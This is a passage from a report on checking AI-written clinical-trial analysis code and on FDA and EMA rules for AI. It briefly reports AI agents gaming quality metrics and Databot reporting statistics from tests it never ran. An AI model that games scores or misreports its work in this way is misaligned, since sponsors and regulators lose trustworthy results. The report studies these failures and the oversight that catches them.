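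They trace the remaining mismatches to ambiguities that the agent had flagged in advance, but that doesn't seem to explain all of them. The agent flagged no ambiguities in the laboratory dataset, yet one variable there matched in only 96.2% of records.

The test can't measure c either, because Claude didn't write the validated datasets. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that two sessions with the same model will tend to misread the same things, and they rely on the human programmer to notice when this happens.

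### PROVE: an LLM reads the labels and rules judge the numbers

Another approach is to check the finished tables. PROVE, a checker that Lu and colleagues built for this purpose, gives the LLM a much narrower job than writing a second program. It turns each table cell into a record of the value, its meaning and its source. It then links related records, such as those for a count that appears in both a table and a listing.

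Fixed rules recompute percentages and check that each mean lies between the minimum and maximum, and that patients with and without an event add up to the total. They also compare related tables. A sponsor can add its own rules. The LLM may suggest checks after reading the statistical analysis plan, but a fixed rule or a person determines whether a number is wrong. Each finding shows the expected value, the printed value and the location, so a reviewer can confirm it quickly.

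To test PROVE, Lu and colleagues simulated ten Phase 3 lung cancer trials, from the raw patient data to the finished tables. They copied each set of tables and planted 15 errors in each copy. When the tables used standard labels, PROVE found all the errors and raised no false alarms, even without an LLM.

They then reworded some of the labels and compared four ways of matching them, along with a review by people:

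| Method | Mean recall | Range of recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.527 | 0.385 to 0.667 | 0.986 |
| Fuzzy matching, by similar spelling | 0.588 | 0.462 to 0.750 | 0.988 |
| Embeddings, by numerical similarity of meaning | 0.527 | 0.385 to 0.667 | 0.986 |
| LLM (ChatGPT 5.2) | 0.993 | 0.929 to 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Manual review | 0.467 | 0.200 to 0.667 | 0.526 |

Recall is the share of planted errors that the method found, and precision is the share of its findings that were planted errors. Fuzzy matching helped only a little, probably because labels with the same meaning can share few letters. Embeddings didn't help, possibly because table labels are short. PROVE with the LLM missed one error across all ten trials, which was in the patient counts behind a Kaplan-Meier estimate.

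For the manual review, seven biostatisticians each checked the tables from one trial. They couldn't use AI tools, but they could write checks in R or SAS. They had to spend at least 15 minutes, and the researchers encouraged them to continue for up to another 45. On average they found slightly less than half of the planted errors. Finding the ones they missed often required recalculating values or comparing tables. Almost half of what they flagged was not a planted error, and many of these false alarms were hazard ratios or confidence intervals that merely looked suspicious.

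These figures describe a hurried check, so they don't show that PROVE is better than normal quality control, in which programmers may spend days writing an independent program. Lu and colleagues make the same point. The comparison also favoured PROVE because it had rules written for exactly the kinds of error the researchers planted.

The experiment's main limit is that every planted error belonged to a class that the rules covered, so the recall of 0.993 mostly measures how well the LLM recognised labels. Nobody yet knows what share of errors in real trials belongs to those classes, but if it were only 60%, PROVE could find at most 60% of the errors. Lu and colleagues plan to expand the rules using old quality-control records and published corrections.

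The headache cell, 15 (6.3%), is wrong even though its arithmetic is correct. A rule could catch the error by comparing the cell with a listing that names only 12 patients. PROVE can't detect an error that is the same in every table and listing, such as one caused by a wrong safety population flag.

### AI reviewers

An LLM can also review the code itself. In November 2025, the software company SAS and the testing company SGS announced that they were developing an agent to compare clinical programs with the statistical analysis plan, identify mistakes and correct them. When an agent corrects code, it creates a new version, so someone has to check the corrections too.

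*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies published up to October 2026 on methods for improving code written by LLMs. It is mainly about readability, speed and security, and treats correctness as something those improvements shouldn't damage, so its evidence on statistical mistakes is indirect. Several of its findings are still relevant.

Many of the reported gains from reviewer agents may come from extra computing. A reviewer agent uses additional calls to a model, and the same calls could instead produce several complete programs, from which software picks the best. Kadam compared the two approaches on four models, using equal numbers of calls. Picking the best program matched or beat a reviewer agent in at least 13 of 16 comparisons of code quality. On contest problems too new for the models to have seen in training, none of the methods measurably changed correctness.

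Picking the best of several programs isn't a safe substitute, however, because the result depends on how the software ranks them. With two of the models, choosing from more programs made the final code fail more of the hidden tests. If the software ranks programs by how tidy their code is, it can easily choose a tidy program that counts rows.

An agent's review of its own code works mainly when the agent has outside evidence, such as test results or measurements. Tests that the agent writes itself are a poor source of this evidence. Kadam cites a false-positive rate of 16.3% for the tests that Reflexion, an early system, wrote for its own programs. Other agents raised an automatic quality score without improving the code, and in one case deleted code received a perfect score for maintainability.

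Repeated revision can also make code worse. In one study in the review, a model repeatedly revised ten secure programs to improve them, and after five rounds critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. A sponsor should therefore rerun every check after each revision, including those the previous version passed.

The appearance of code can influence an AI reviewer too. Kadam cites a test in which every LLM judge changed its scores after superficial edits, such as renamed variables or added comments. A comment reading "count patients with a headache" above a line that counts rows might mislead the reviewer. Removing the agent's comments before the review would avoid this. The reviewer should also be given related programs together, because otherwise it may pass two programs with conflicting rules, much as the AI auditor of the football analyses passed runs that reached different conclusions.

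There is little direct evidence on how well AI reviewers find mistakes in statistical code. Kubota and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on published social science in which AI-led teams were substantially worse than human-only or AI-assisted teams at identifying coding and data errors, though models have improved a great deal since then. For now, it makes sense to use an AI reviewer in addition to other checks. A programmer can quickly verify each problem it reports, but a report of no problems is not a good reason to skip another check.

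### Choosing checks by risk

Few sponsors can apply every check to 500 outputs. *From Automation to Audit-Readiness*, published by the contract research company Cytel, recommends full double programming for high-risk analyses, peer review with automated tests for medium-risk outputs, and mainly automation for low-risk outputs.

The sponsor should judge a program by what depends on it as well as by the output it produces. The program that sets the safety population flag doesn't produce a table, but a mistake in it affects every safety table in the report. That program and the main efficacy analysis are probably the best uses of a human second programmer who works only from the specification. For a routine adverse event table, a second program written by another developer's model, together with unit tests and invariants, may be enough.

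## What regulators require of AI in an analysis

Checking a program shows whether it is right, but a regulator may also ask why the sponsor trusts the computer system that ran it and, if an AI model made some of the judgements, why the sponsor trusts that model. The rules for computer systems are fairly settled, but most of those for AI models are unfinished. The FDA's main guidance on AI in drug submissions is still a draft, as is the strictest European text on LLMs, which covers drug manufacturing.

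### Validating a system and verifying a program

Verification means checking a single program or result, for example whether `t_ae.R` counts patients and whether 12 is the right answer. Validation is documented evidence that a system is fit for its intended use. The system might be a server with R and its packages, or a coding agent with its model, instructions and permissions.

A sponsor needs to validate its software and also check each program. A validated copy of SAS will still count headaches instead of patients with headaches if the program is written that way. A programmer who checks one agent-written program thoroughly learns little about the next one the agent writes.

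Under ICH E6(R3), sponsors validate the computer systems in a trial in proportion to their risk. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), finalized in February, explains this approach in more detail for software that medical device makers use in production and quality management. The guidance doesn't govern the analysis of drug trials, but its method is easy to apply there, and the FDA lists AI tools among the software it can cover.

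The manufacturer first states what the software is for. It then considers how a software failure could harm the device's safety or quality, and does no more validation than that risk requires. The guidance sorts risk into two classes, high and not high, according to Clinical Leader (2026). The FDA warns that testing alone is often not enough to establish confidence in software, so manufacturers should also try to prevent defects during development. They can also use evidence from monitoring the software in use and from the supplier's own validation.

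How much validation an agent needs depends heavily on its stated use. If a sponsor uses an agent to draft programs for safety tables and a programmer then verifies each program, the programmer has a good chance of catching the agent's mistakes. The sponsor could therefore validate this use with a moderate test on completed studies, much as Johnson & Johnson's programmers tested their system.

Now suppose that the sponsor lets the same agent decide which tables need no human check. The sponsor then has to know how often the agent passes a wrong table. To show with 95% confidence that it passes fewer than 1% of them, the sponsor would need a test with about 300 wrong tables, and the agent would have to catch every one:

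0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the supplier then updates the model, this evidence may no longer apply, and the sponsor has to decide how much of the test to repeat.

The FDA may soon cover such cases directly. *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2026) reports that the agency's drug centre, CDER, added four planned guidances to its agenda in July 2026, including one on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical research. It also reports plans to update Part 11, the rule on electronic records. Neither is certain to appear, as the FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) states that the agency need not issue every guidance on the list.

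### How an R package gets accepted

Validating R is a separate problem because most analyses depend on packages that outside developers write and update. The R Validation Hub, a cross-industry group, recommends judging a package by its purpose, how well its developers maintain it, how thoroughly they have tested it and how widely people use it. The group's free tool, *riskmetric*, collects some of this information automatically, though the group now works mostly on a successor, *val.meter*.

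Etikala and Duran (2026), in *Trusting Your R Packages*, describe how this works at a statistical centre in Seattle that analyses clinical trials. The centre validates its own R packages against written specifications, which can take several months for each. It could not do that for about 200 external packages, so it fixed the version of each one and ran a script to collect evidence:

- For packages from CRAN, the main public archive, and from Bioconductor, a similar archive for biology, the script retrieves the archive's own check results.
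- For packages from GitHub, where anyone can publish code, the centre runs R's standard package check itself and confirms that the package has tests and passes them.
- A second script gathers background information, such as documentation and the number of other packages that each one relies on.

CRAN mainly keeps check results for the current version of a package, but the centre's fixed versions were sometimes older, so the centre also ran its own checks on those versions.

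The people who lead each study decide whether a package that passes is suitable for their analysis. They may require further testing if the package will calculate the primary endpoint or run an early analysis that could stop the trial. Etikala and Duran chose not to reduce the evidence to a single risk score because a score can hide the reason for concern.

A sponsor can restrict an agent to these approved packages, but the code the agent writes is new. It has no other users who might have reported a bug, so the sponsor has to verify it directly.

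### The FDA's seven steps

When a model's output becomes part of the evidence, the sponsor also has to justify relying on the model. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps for this. It calls the goal "credibility", meaning evidence-based trust in a model's performance for one particular use.

A hypothetical trial of a heart drug shows how the steps work. The primary endpoint is the number of hospital stays for heart failure. Patients have 600 hospital stays for any reason, and an AI agent reads the records of each stay and decides whether heart failure was the cause. This is run-time use, because the agent's judgements become the endpoint data.

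**Step 1: define the question.** Here it is "Which hospital stays were for heart failure, as the trial protocol defines it?"

**Step 2: define the context of use.** The context of use is the model's specific role and scope. The sponsor might write that the agent reads discharge letters, blood tests and X-ray reports and classifies each hospital stay as heart failure or not. The sponsor also has to state whether anything besides the agent's answer will determine the classification. "The agent supports endpoint assessment" would be too vague, because it could describe anything from sorting documents to deciding every case.

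**Step 3 is to assess the model risk**, which has two parts. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer to the question were wrong. The sponsor rates each separately and then combines them.

In the FDA's first example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence is therefore high. The consequence of a mistake is also high, because someone could have a life-threatening reaction at home, so the overall risk is high. In the second example, from manufacturing, a model checks images of vials for the right amount of liquid. The consequence is high because a wrong amount could lead to a medication error, but the model's influence is low because the manufacturer also measures a sample from every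 batch. The overall risk is medium.

Applied to the heart trial, this gives something like the following:

| Use of the agent | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone classifies every stay for the main endpoint | High | High | High |
| Cardiologists classify every stay independently, and the agent only flags cases for a second look | Low | High | Medium |
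| The agent flags cases for an exploratory table that supports no claim about the drug | Low | Low | Low |

Adding cardiologists lowers the agent's influence, but only if they judge the records themselves rather than merely approve its answers. It doesn't lower the consequence, since a wrong endpoint could still lead the FDA to approve a drug that doesn't work.

**Step 4: plan how to establish credibility.** The amount of detail depends on the risk. The FDA may ask for very little for a low-risk model. For a high-risk one, it may ask for everything on a long list, including the model's inputs, outputs and design, its training data, and how the sponsor will test it.

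Parts of this list are better suited to a model that the sponsor trained itself than to an LLM from a supplier. For example, the FDA asks sponsors that use a pre-trained model to specify the dataset it was pre-trained on, which they usually can't do for a supplier's LLM. The FDA asks for the listed information only "as applicable", so the sponsor would have to discuss with the FDA what it can provide instead, most obviously a stronger test of the model.

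The test records have to be independent of the records used to develop the model. For the agent, those include any records the sponsor used to improve the agent's instructions. Suppose cardiologists independently classify a new set of hospital stays, of which 100 were for heart failure, and the agent finds 95 of them. The FDA wants a confidence interval with every such estimate, and here it runs from about 89% to 98%. If the sponsor had decided in advance that the agent must find at least 90%, this test would be too small to show whether it meets that requirement.

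An overall accuracy figure isn't enough either, because what matters in a trial is how the errors fall between the two groups. Suppose that the groups are the same size, that the true number of heart failure stays is 80 on the drug and 120 on placebo, and that each group also had 200 stays for other reasons:

| Agent's errors | Drug | Placebo | Ratio | Stays classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
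| None | 80 | 120 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Misses 5% of heart failure stays, wrongly includes 5% of others | 86 | 124 | 0.69 | 95% |
| Misses 5%, wrongly includes 15% of others | 106 | 144 | 0.74 | 88% |
| Misses 15% on the drug but 5% on placebo, wrongly includes 5% of others | 78 | 124 | 0.63 | 94% |

In the second and third rows, the agent has the same error rates in both groups, which makes the drug look less effective than it is. In the last row, the agent is more accurate than in the third, but its errors favour the drug. This could happen if the drug lowers blood pressure and the agent tends to attribute the hospital stay to low blood pressure. The sponsor should therefore compare error rates between the groups, and someone outside the blinded team has to make the comparison.

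The FDA makes two further recommendations that suit agents well. If a person works with the model, the sponsor should test the two together rather than the model alone. Repeated runs on the same records can also help show how uncertain the output is.

**Step 5 is to carry out the plan.** The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it first. Otherwise, a sponsor could classify 600 stays and then learn that the FDA considers the test set unsuitable.

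In step 6, the sponsor writes a report on the results and any departures from the plan. The sponsor asks the FDA in advance whether to submit the report or keep it ready for an inspection.

**In step 7, the sponsor decides whether the model is good enough.** Suppose the agent did well overall but missed many hospital stays among patients with kidney disease, which can also cause swelling and breathlessness. The sponsor could have cardiologists read all of these patients' records, which would reduce the agent's influence. It could also improve the agent and test it again on new records, switch to another method, or stop using the agent for this task.

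The draft also covers models, mainly in manufacturing, that stay in use for years and may change. In the heart trial, the sponsor can avoid most of the problems a changing model causes by classifying all the stays in one batch with one version of the model.

### Does the guidance cover code that an agent wrote?

The draft covers AI used "to produce information or data intended to support regulatory decision-making" about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It clearly covers the agent in the heart trial. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that writes the headache program, because R, rather than the agent, computes the number.

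The relevant exclusion covers "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows and drafting a submission, but only for uses that "do not impact patient safety, drug quality, or the reliability of results" from a study. A program that counts rows plainly affects the reliability of the result, whether a person or a model wrote the code. A sponsor could still argue that writing code is an internal workflow and that the model had no part in computing the 5.0%.

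The draft doesn't settle the point, but the most sensible reading is probably that it depends on how the work is checked. If a human programmer has independently written the same analysis from the specification and the results match, the evidence for the number comes from the two programs, and nobody has to trust the model. If one agent wrote the program, a second session of the same agent checked it, and no person read either, the sponsor is depending on the model's reliability, and it would be hard to call the agent a mere convenience.

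Whether the guidance applies may make little practical difference for well-verified code. If the FDA decided that it did, the independent program would count as other evidence, so the model's influence would be low. The sponsor would mostly have to describe checks that it needed anyway. The FDA invites sponsors to ask early if they aren't sure whether a use is in scope, and an agent that writes the main efficacy analysis seems worth asking about.

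Even if the code is outside the guidance, the rules on records and prespecification still apply to it.

### Still a draft

The FDA published the guidance as a draft in January 2025 and had not finalised it by late October 2026. Its website still marked the draft "Not for implementation" in June, and *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, its list of new drug guidances, had no final version as of 20 October. The list does include the final version of ICH M15, on mathematical models in drug development, which uses a similar approach to model risk. Even a final version of the AI guidance would contain recommendations, not legal requirements, so a sponsor could use another method that satisfies the law.

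Staff changes may partly explain the delay. The FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer all left in 2026, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The acting commissioner has said AI is still a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, a contact named on the draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency's overall work on AI.

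The final version may have a different title because, under an executive order, FDA (2026) now uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence".

### Ten principles shared with Europe

In January 2026, the FDA and EMA published ten joint principles of good AI practice in drug development. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* says companies "can consider" them, so they are voluntary. The principles most relevant to an analysis are to define the context of use, document where the data came from and how it was processed, and test the whole system, including the people who work with it.

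These are broad enough that a sponsor following the FDA's seven steps would probably meet them. They don't specify a maximum error rate for an agent or a number of test cases. Their main value may be in letting a sponsor organise its evidence the same way for both agencies. The two agencies are also writing a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms, which they planned to publish by the end of 2026.

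### Annex 22: a European ban on LLMs in critical manufacturing

The EU's draft Annex 22, published in July 2025, is much stricter. It is part of the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), so it applies to making medicines, not to the analysis of clinical trials. It is still relevant here because it is the clearest statement so far of why a medicines regulator might refuse to accept an LLM.

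The draft covers only models that are static (they don't change during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). According to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), LLMs "should not be used" for critical tasks, which are those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other tasks, such as drafting a training document, a company may use an LLM if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the output.

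The draft excludes LLMs by name, even those that are static and deterministic, so variable output can't be the whole reason for the exclusion. A manufacturer could meet both conditions by running an open LLM on its own computers, never updating it, and using server software that gives identical text every time.

The better argument for the exclusion is that an LLM can't easily meet the draft's other requirements. Drapeau discusses four of them. The last column of the table adds a partial remedy for each, but these remedies don't come from the draft.

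| Requirement | Difficulty with an LLM | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test data that played no part in training | The supplier rarely discloses the training data | Test on private records created after the model's release |
| A record of which features of the input led to the result | The LLM's explanation is just more generated text | Have the model cite the passage it relied on, so that a person can check it |
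| A confidence score, with "undecided" for low scores | A high probability for a word doesn't mean that the statement is true | Measure how often answers with high scores are wrong |
| Control over changes to the model | The supplier can change a hosted model | Run an open model in-house |

Fresh records and an in-house model largely solve the problems they address, but citations and confidence scores help less. A cited passage doesn't prove that the model based its answer on it, and confidence scores may be less reliable on unfamiliar records than on the test set.

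A new system must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This is hard to show for any kind of model because, as Drapeau points out, most companies have never measured how often their staff make mistakes. Similarly, in trial programming, companies have relied on double programming for decades, yet there is little published evidence on how many errors it misses.

### Objections and second thoughts

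Many respondents to the public consultation, which closed in October 2025, supported potentially allowing LLMs in manufacturing, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the announcement of a later workshop.

One argument against the ban is that drug makers already control processes that vary. Laboratory tests that use living cells give varying results, so manufacturers set limits on the variation and monitor it. People's work varies too. Drapeau argues that companies should treat LLMs similarly, by testing whether a particular person using a particular version of a system can do a particular task to a set standard. Drapeau compares this to a standard exercise in sterile manufacturing, in which staff go through the whole process with a harmless liquid in place of the drug to test the room, the equipment and the people together.

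This argument is a reasonable answer to the complaint about varying output, but a weaker answer to the other difficulties. A manufacturer knows roughly why a cell-based test varies and can tell when it has gone out of range, whereas an LLM may read a thousand routine records correctly and then misread an unusual one without any sign of an error. The argument also depends on the human reviewer noticing the error.

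The draft already links the two kinds of evidence. If a company has done less testing of a model that advises a person, it has to monitor that person's performance as it would for manual work. A person may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model. A revised annex could extend this to LLMs, although reviewing every output might cancel out most of the time they save.

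EMA held its workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts spoke in public on the first day, and the group drafting the annex met in private on the second. The main subject was guardrails, which are controls around a model that block or flag bad output. EMA asked the experts how reliably guardrails can stop invented data, what evidence would prove that they work, and how they could stay effective when the model changes. It also asked whether AI should be kept out of some critical decisions whatever the safeguards.

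These questions suggest that EMA is seriously considering a way to allow LLMs, at least for some critical uses. Drapeau agrees, but acknowledges that this is a personal reading of the agency's behaviour. As of August 2026, the July 2025 text was still the published position. The drafting group planned to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data steering group, put publication in early 2027.

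The annex may not apply to ordinary code that an agent wrote. It covers models that learned their function from data, whereas ordinary code follows explicit instructions. If a factory uses an agent to write a program, then verifies and freezes it, the program would seem to fall under Annex 11, the general rules for computer systems. But the sentence against using LLMs in critical applications could also cover using them to write critical code. The final text would be more useful if it settled this.

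### What Europe is preparing for trials

EMA is working on separate guidance for clinical trials. In June 2026 its timetable looked like this:

| Planned document | Subject | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Annex to the good clinical practice rules | Computerised systems in trials | Mature draft in late 2026 |
| Guidance on AI in clinical development | AI in trials and in the evidence for approval | Workshop in early 2027, completion in 2027 |
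| Questions and answers on AI in pharmacovigilance | AI in monitoring the safety of medicines | Public consultation in spring 2027 |

The guidance on clinical development is likely to matter most for agents that analyse trials, but it is at an early stage. According to notes of a meeting with industry (EMA, 2026), it is still in "scoping and drafting", and a concept paper will be released for public comment first. The participants discussed whether the guidance should cover both applications to run a trial and applications to sell a medicine. An agent's analysis would mostly appear in the latter.

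Industry representatives asked for practical rules proportionate to risk. They wanted to know how regulators will sort uses of AI into risk classes, what validation and documentation regulators will expect, and how companies should oversee models that change. They also asked EMA to stay close to the FDA's draft and to ICH M15. If it does, a sponsor could probably use one description of an agent's context of use and risk for both agencies.

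The proposed EU Biotech Act would formally task EMA with writing AI guidance for the whole life of a medicine, and has a separate provision on AI in clinical trials. In June the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it. EMA has set up a group to keep its AI documents consistent, and one of the group's first jobs is to compare Annex 22 with planned general guidance on machine learning. That should make EMA less likely to treat the same model differently in a factory and in a trial without good reason.

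A worldwide guideline seems further off. Proposals for one at ICH are emerging, but according to the minutes, European guidance comes first. For now, a sponsor that wants to use an agent for more than writing verified code has to agree on its evidence with each regulator separately.

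## Human review and responsibility

Most of the rules for AI in drug work, including the EU's draft Annex 22, depend on a person at some point. People often call this having "a human in the loop", but the phrase can mean three different jobs:

| Job | Skill | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Enough programming to see what a plan or command will do | Seconds or minutes, many times, while the agent waits | The proposed step, the SAP, and the files the step will change |
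| Checking the finished work | Programming, statistics and knowledge of the disease | Minutes to hours for each output | The code, its output, the data and the SAP |
| Bearing responsibility | Enough of all three to judge whether the checks were adequate | Hours for each package | Who checked what, what they found, and what nobody checked |

One person may approve an agent's actions, check its output and sign the result, but doing one of these does not cover the others. A programmer who clicks "approve" forty times in a session may still not have checked the resulting table, and the statistician who signs it may have done neither. ICH E9 expects a qualified and experienced statistician to take responsibility for a trial's statistical work. That statistician need not reread every program, but must know who did and have the authority to refuse to sign.

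### What step-by-step approval can catch

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. This can stop an agent from deleting a dataset, but it is a poor way to find a wrong result, because a request to run `t_ae.R` looks the same whether the program counts patients or rows.

People also get used to approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. But testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937, according to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the comparison to justify less manual approval in a product it sells,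 so it had an interest in the outcome.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and each contains more to disagree with. This is an argument for stopping at a few important points, as Johnson & Johnson's system does, instead of asking before every command.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested stops for human approval in complete research projects in economics and health, run by agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one version, the agents worked without interruption and wrote their own analysis code. In the other, fixed programs handled the data and the estimation, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. Expert reviewers found a critical failure in 72 of 100 runs of the first version and 16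 of 100 of the second.

The drop to 16% does not mean that the other 84 runs produced good research. If the person refused to approve a flawed paper, the researchers counted that as a success, and only 65% of the runs had a credible method for establishing cause and effect. Human approval was also only part of the difference. In a smaller experiment with 20 runs of each kind, Zhu and colleagues removed one safeguard at a time:

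| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Code written by the agent | 45% failed | 70% failed |

The fixed programs seem to have helped at least as much as the people, though 20 runs are too few to rank the two.

### The firm whose agent "never told" it

The clearest regulatory case about missing human review comes from manufacturing. In October 2025, FDA inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drug products in Livonia, Michigan. The firm told them that, to comply with FDA rules, it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records.

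The inspectors found that Purolea had sold its products without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the required quality. The firm replied that it did not know of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2 April 2026) cited Purolea for failing to review what its AI agents wrote, which the agency described as overreliance on AI. The failure violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. Purolea had already stopped production. If it resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. FDA also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

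Purolea had more basic problems than its use of AI. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who thinks the FDA objected to the missing review, not to drafting documents with AI. This interpretation fits the wording of the warning letter, since the agency set conditions for future use of AI instead of forbidding it.

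A company is responsible for work it gives to an agent. This principle carries over to trial analysis, although the case concerned manufacturing documents and 21 CFR 211.22 does not govern the analysis of a trial. FDA takes the same view of contractors, which it regards as extensions of the manufacturer. A sponsor that submits a wrong headache table could hardly defend itself by saying that the agent had raised no concerns.

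The missing process validation also shows the limits of only reading what an agent has written. A careful reader could have found every sentence in Purolea's procedures accurate and still not noticed that a required step was missing. To notice it, the reader needed the regulation, or enough training to know what it requires. For a trial table, the equivalent is to start from the SAP and look for each requirement in the program, rather than start from the program and check whether each line looks reasonable.

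### Why good agents can be hard to review

Databot is Posit's agent for exploring data in R or Python. When it launched, Posit's Joe Cheng and Sara Altman warned in *Databot is not a flotation device* (2025) that it works well enough to give users "a false sense of security". Its output is fast, confident and mostly right, so users may stop reading the code. Cheng and Altman had seen Databot report statistics from tests it had not run. When a plot came out garbled, it tended to describe the expected pattern rather than what the plot showed.

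They conclude that users still need to know medicine, statistics and coding. In the headache example, users need medical knowledge to classify "pressure behind the eyes", statistics to choose a monthly rate over a percentage, and coding ability to see that `n()` counts rows.

In a talk that November, Cheng presented the argument in a chart comparing four tools by how likely they are to make mistakes and how likely the user is to overlook them. Querychat only turns questions into database queries, which it does well, and shows each query to the user. Ggbot2 adjusts plots while the user watches, so mistakes such as overlapping labels are usually easy to catch. Databot's code goes by quickly, and the user builds up what Cheng calls "review debt", code that still needs checking before anyone relies on the results. ChatGPT's Deep Research works for 5 to 20 minutes at a time, which leaves the user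 even less chance to follow along.

The two axes matter together, because

mistakes that get through = chance of a mistake × chance of overlooking it

A lower error rate for the agent does not by itself mean a lower error rate for the finished tables, because reviewers may check less carefully once they trust the agent. Suppose an older agent gets 10% of tables wrong and a wary reviewer overlooks one in ten of those, leaving 1% of all tables wrong after review. A newer agent gets only 4% wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and overlooks half of those, leaving 2% wrong. These figures are made up, and a reviewer may not relax that much.

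Posit sells a subscription to AI models for its agents, so Cheng and Altman were warning people about their own company's product. The models have improved since then. In a history of the company's agents, Posit (2026) describes the warning as still technically accurate but perhaps "a bit alarmist". Posit Assistant, a more general agent, has replaced Databot. The argument about skills remains more relevant than the list of errors, because recognising a mistake takes the same knowledge even when mistakes are rarer.

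### How well people find the errors

A qualified reviewer may not be enough. Recent experiments suggest that people who check AI-written analyses miss many errors, even when they know errors are likely.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight LLM analyses of sales data. The participants could not program, so they read plain descriptions of the methods and results. Every task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. No flaw was found by all ten participants, and each of them missed some serious ones. They noticed faulty logic more often than omissions. For example, most accepted an explanation of sudden sales peaks that ignored holidays, which marketing staff should know about.

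In a second survey of 18 people, laying out the method in clear steps helped people notice one simple flaw. The task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this in the new layout, compared with five of ten before. When the layout also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed.

Access to the code helps, but not enough. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, showed 90 people with data-related jobs ten claims about an online shop's visitors, four of them wrong. One wrong claim gave the share of visits that came from email for people aged 45 to 70, but the program had left out the age filter. This is much like forgetting to restrict a table to the safety population. Participants rated each claim from −3 (very inaccurate) to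 +3 (very accurate):

| What participants saw | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The claim, code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The claim and its calculation steps, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who could see the code were, on average, undecided about claims that were plainly wrong. More than half of this group were beginners or could not code at all, so statistical programmers would probably do better. For the strong result in the bottom row, the researchers had already marked the errors in red. That result shows that people believe a correct warning, but not what they would do if the checking agent missed the error and marked the claim as correct.

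A study of physicians suggests that reviewers might well accept an agent's wrong answer if it cites a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an LLM's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the LLM was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation and only 35% of the time if it had one. An agent's note that a denominator comes "from SAP section 9.2" might similarly persuade a reviewer who doesn't look up the section.

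Expert reviewers can also do worse with an AI assistant than without one. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to rerun the code of a published social science study, look for coding errors and propose further analyses.

| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
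|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People using ChatGPT freely | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT, with little human input | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The bottom row is weak evidence about current agents, because the teams used models from 2024. The second row is stronger evidence, because it also reflects how people behave when they have help. Researchers with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as those without it. They found a slightly higher number of minor errors, but that difference could be due to chance.

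Software developers show a similar pattern. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which experts who received an LLM's review of some code found additional trivial problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. They had focused on the places the LLM mentioned. Reviewers may therefore do better to read the program before the AI's comments.

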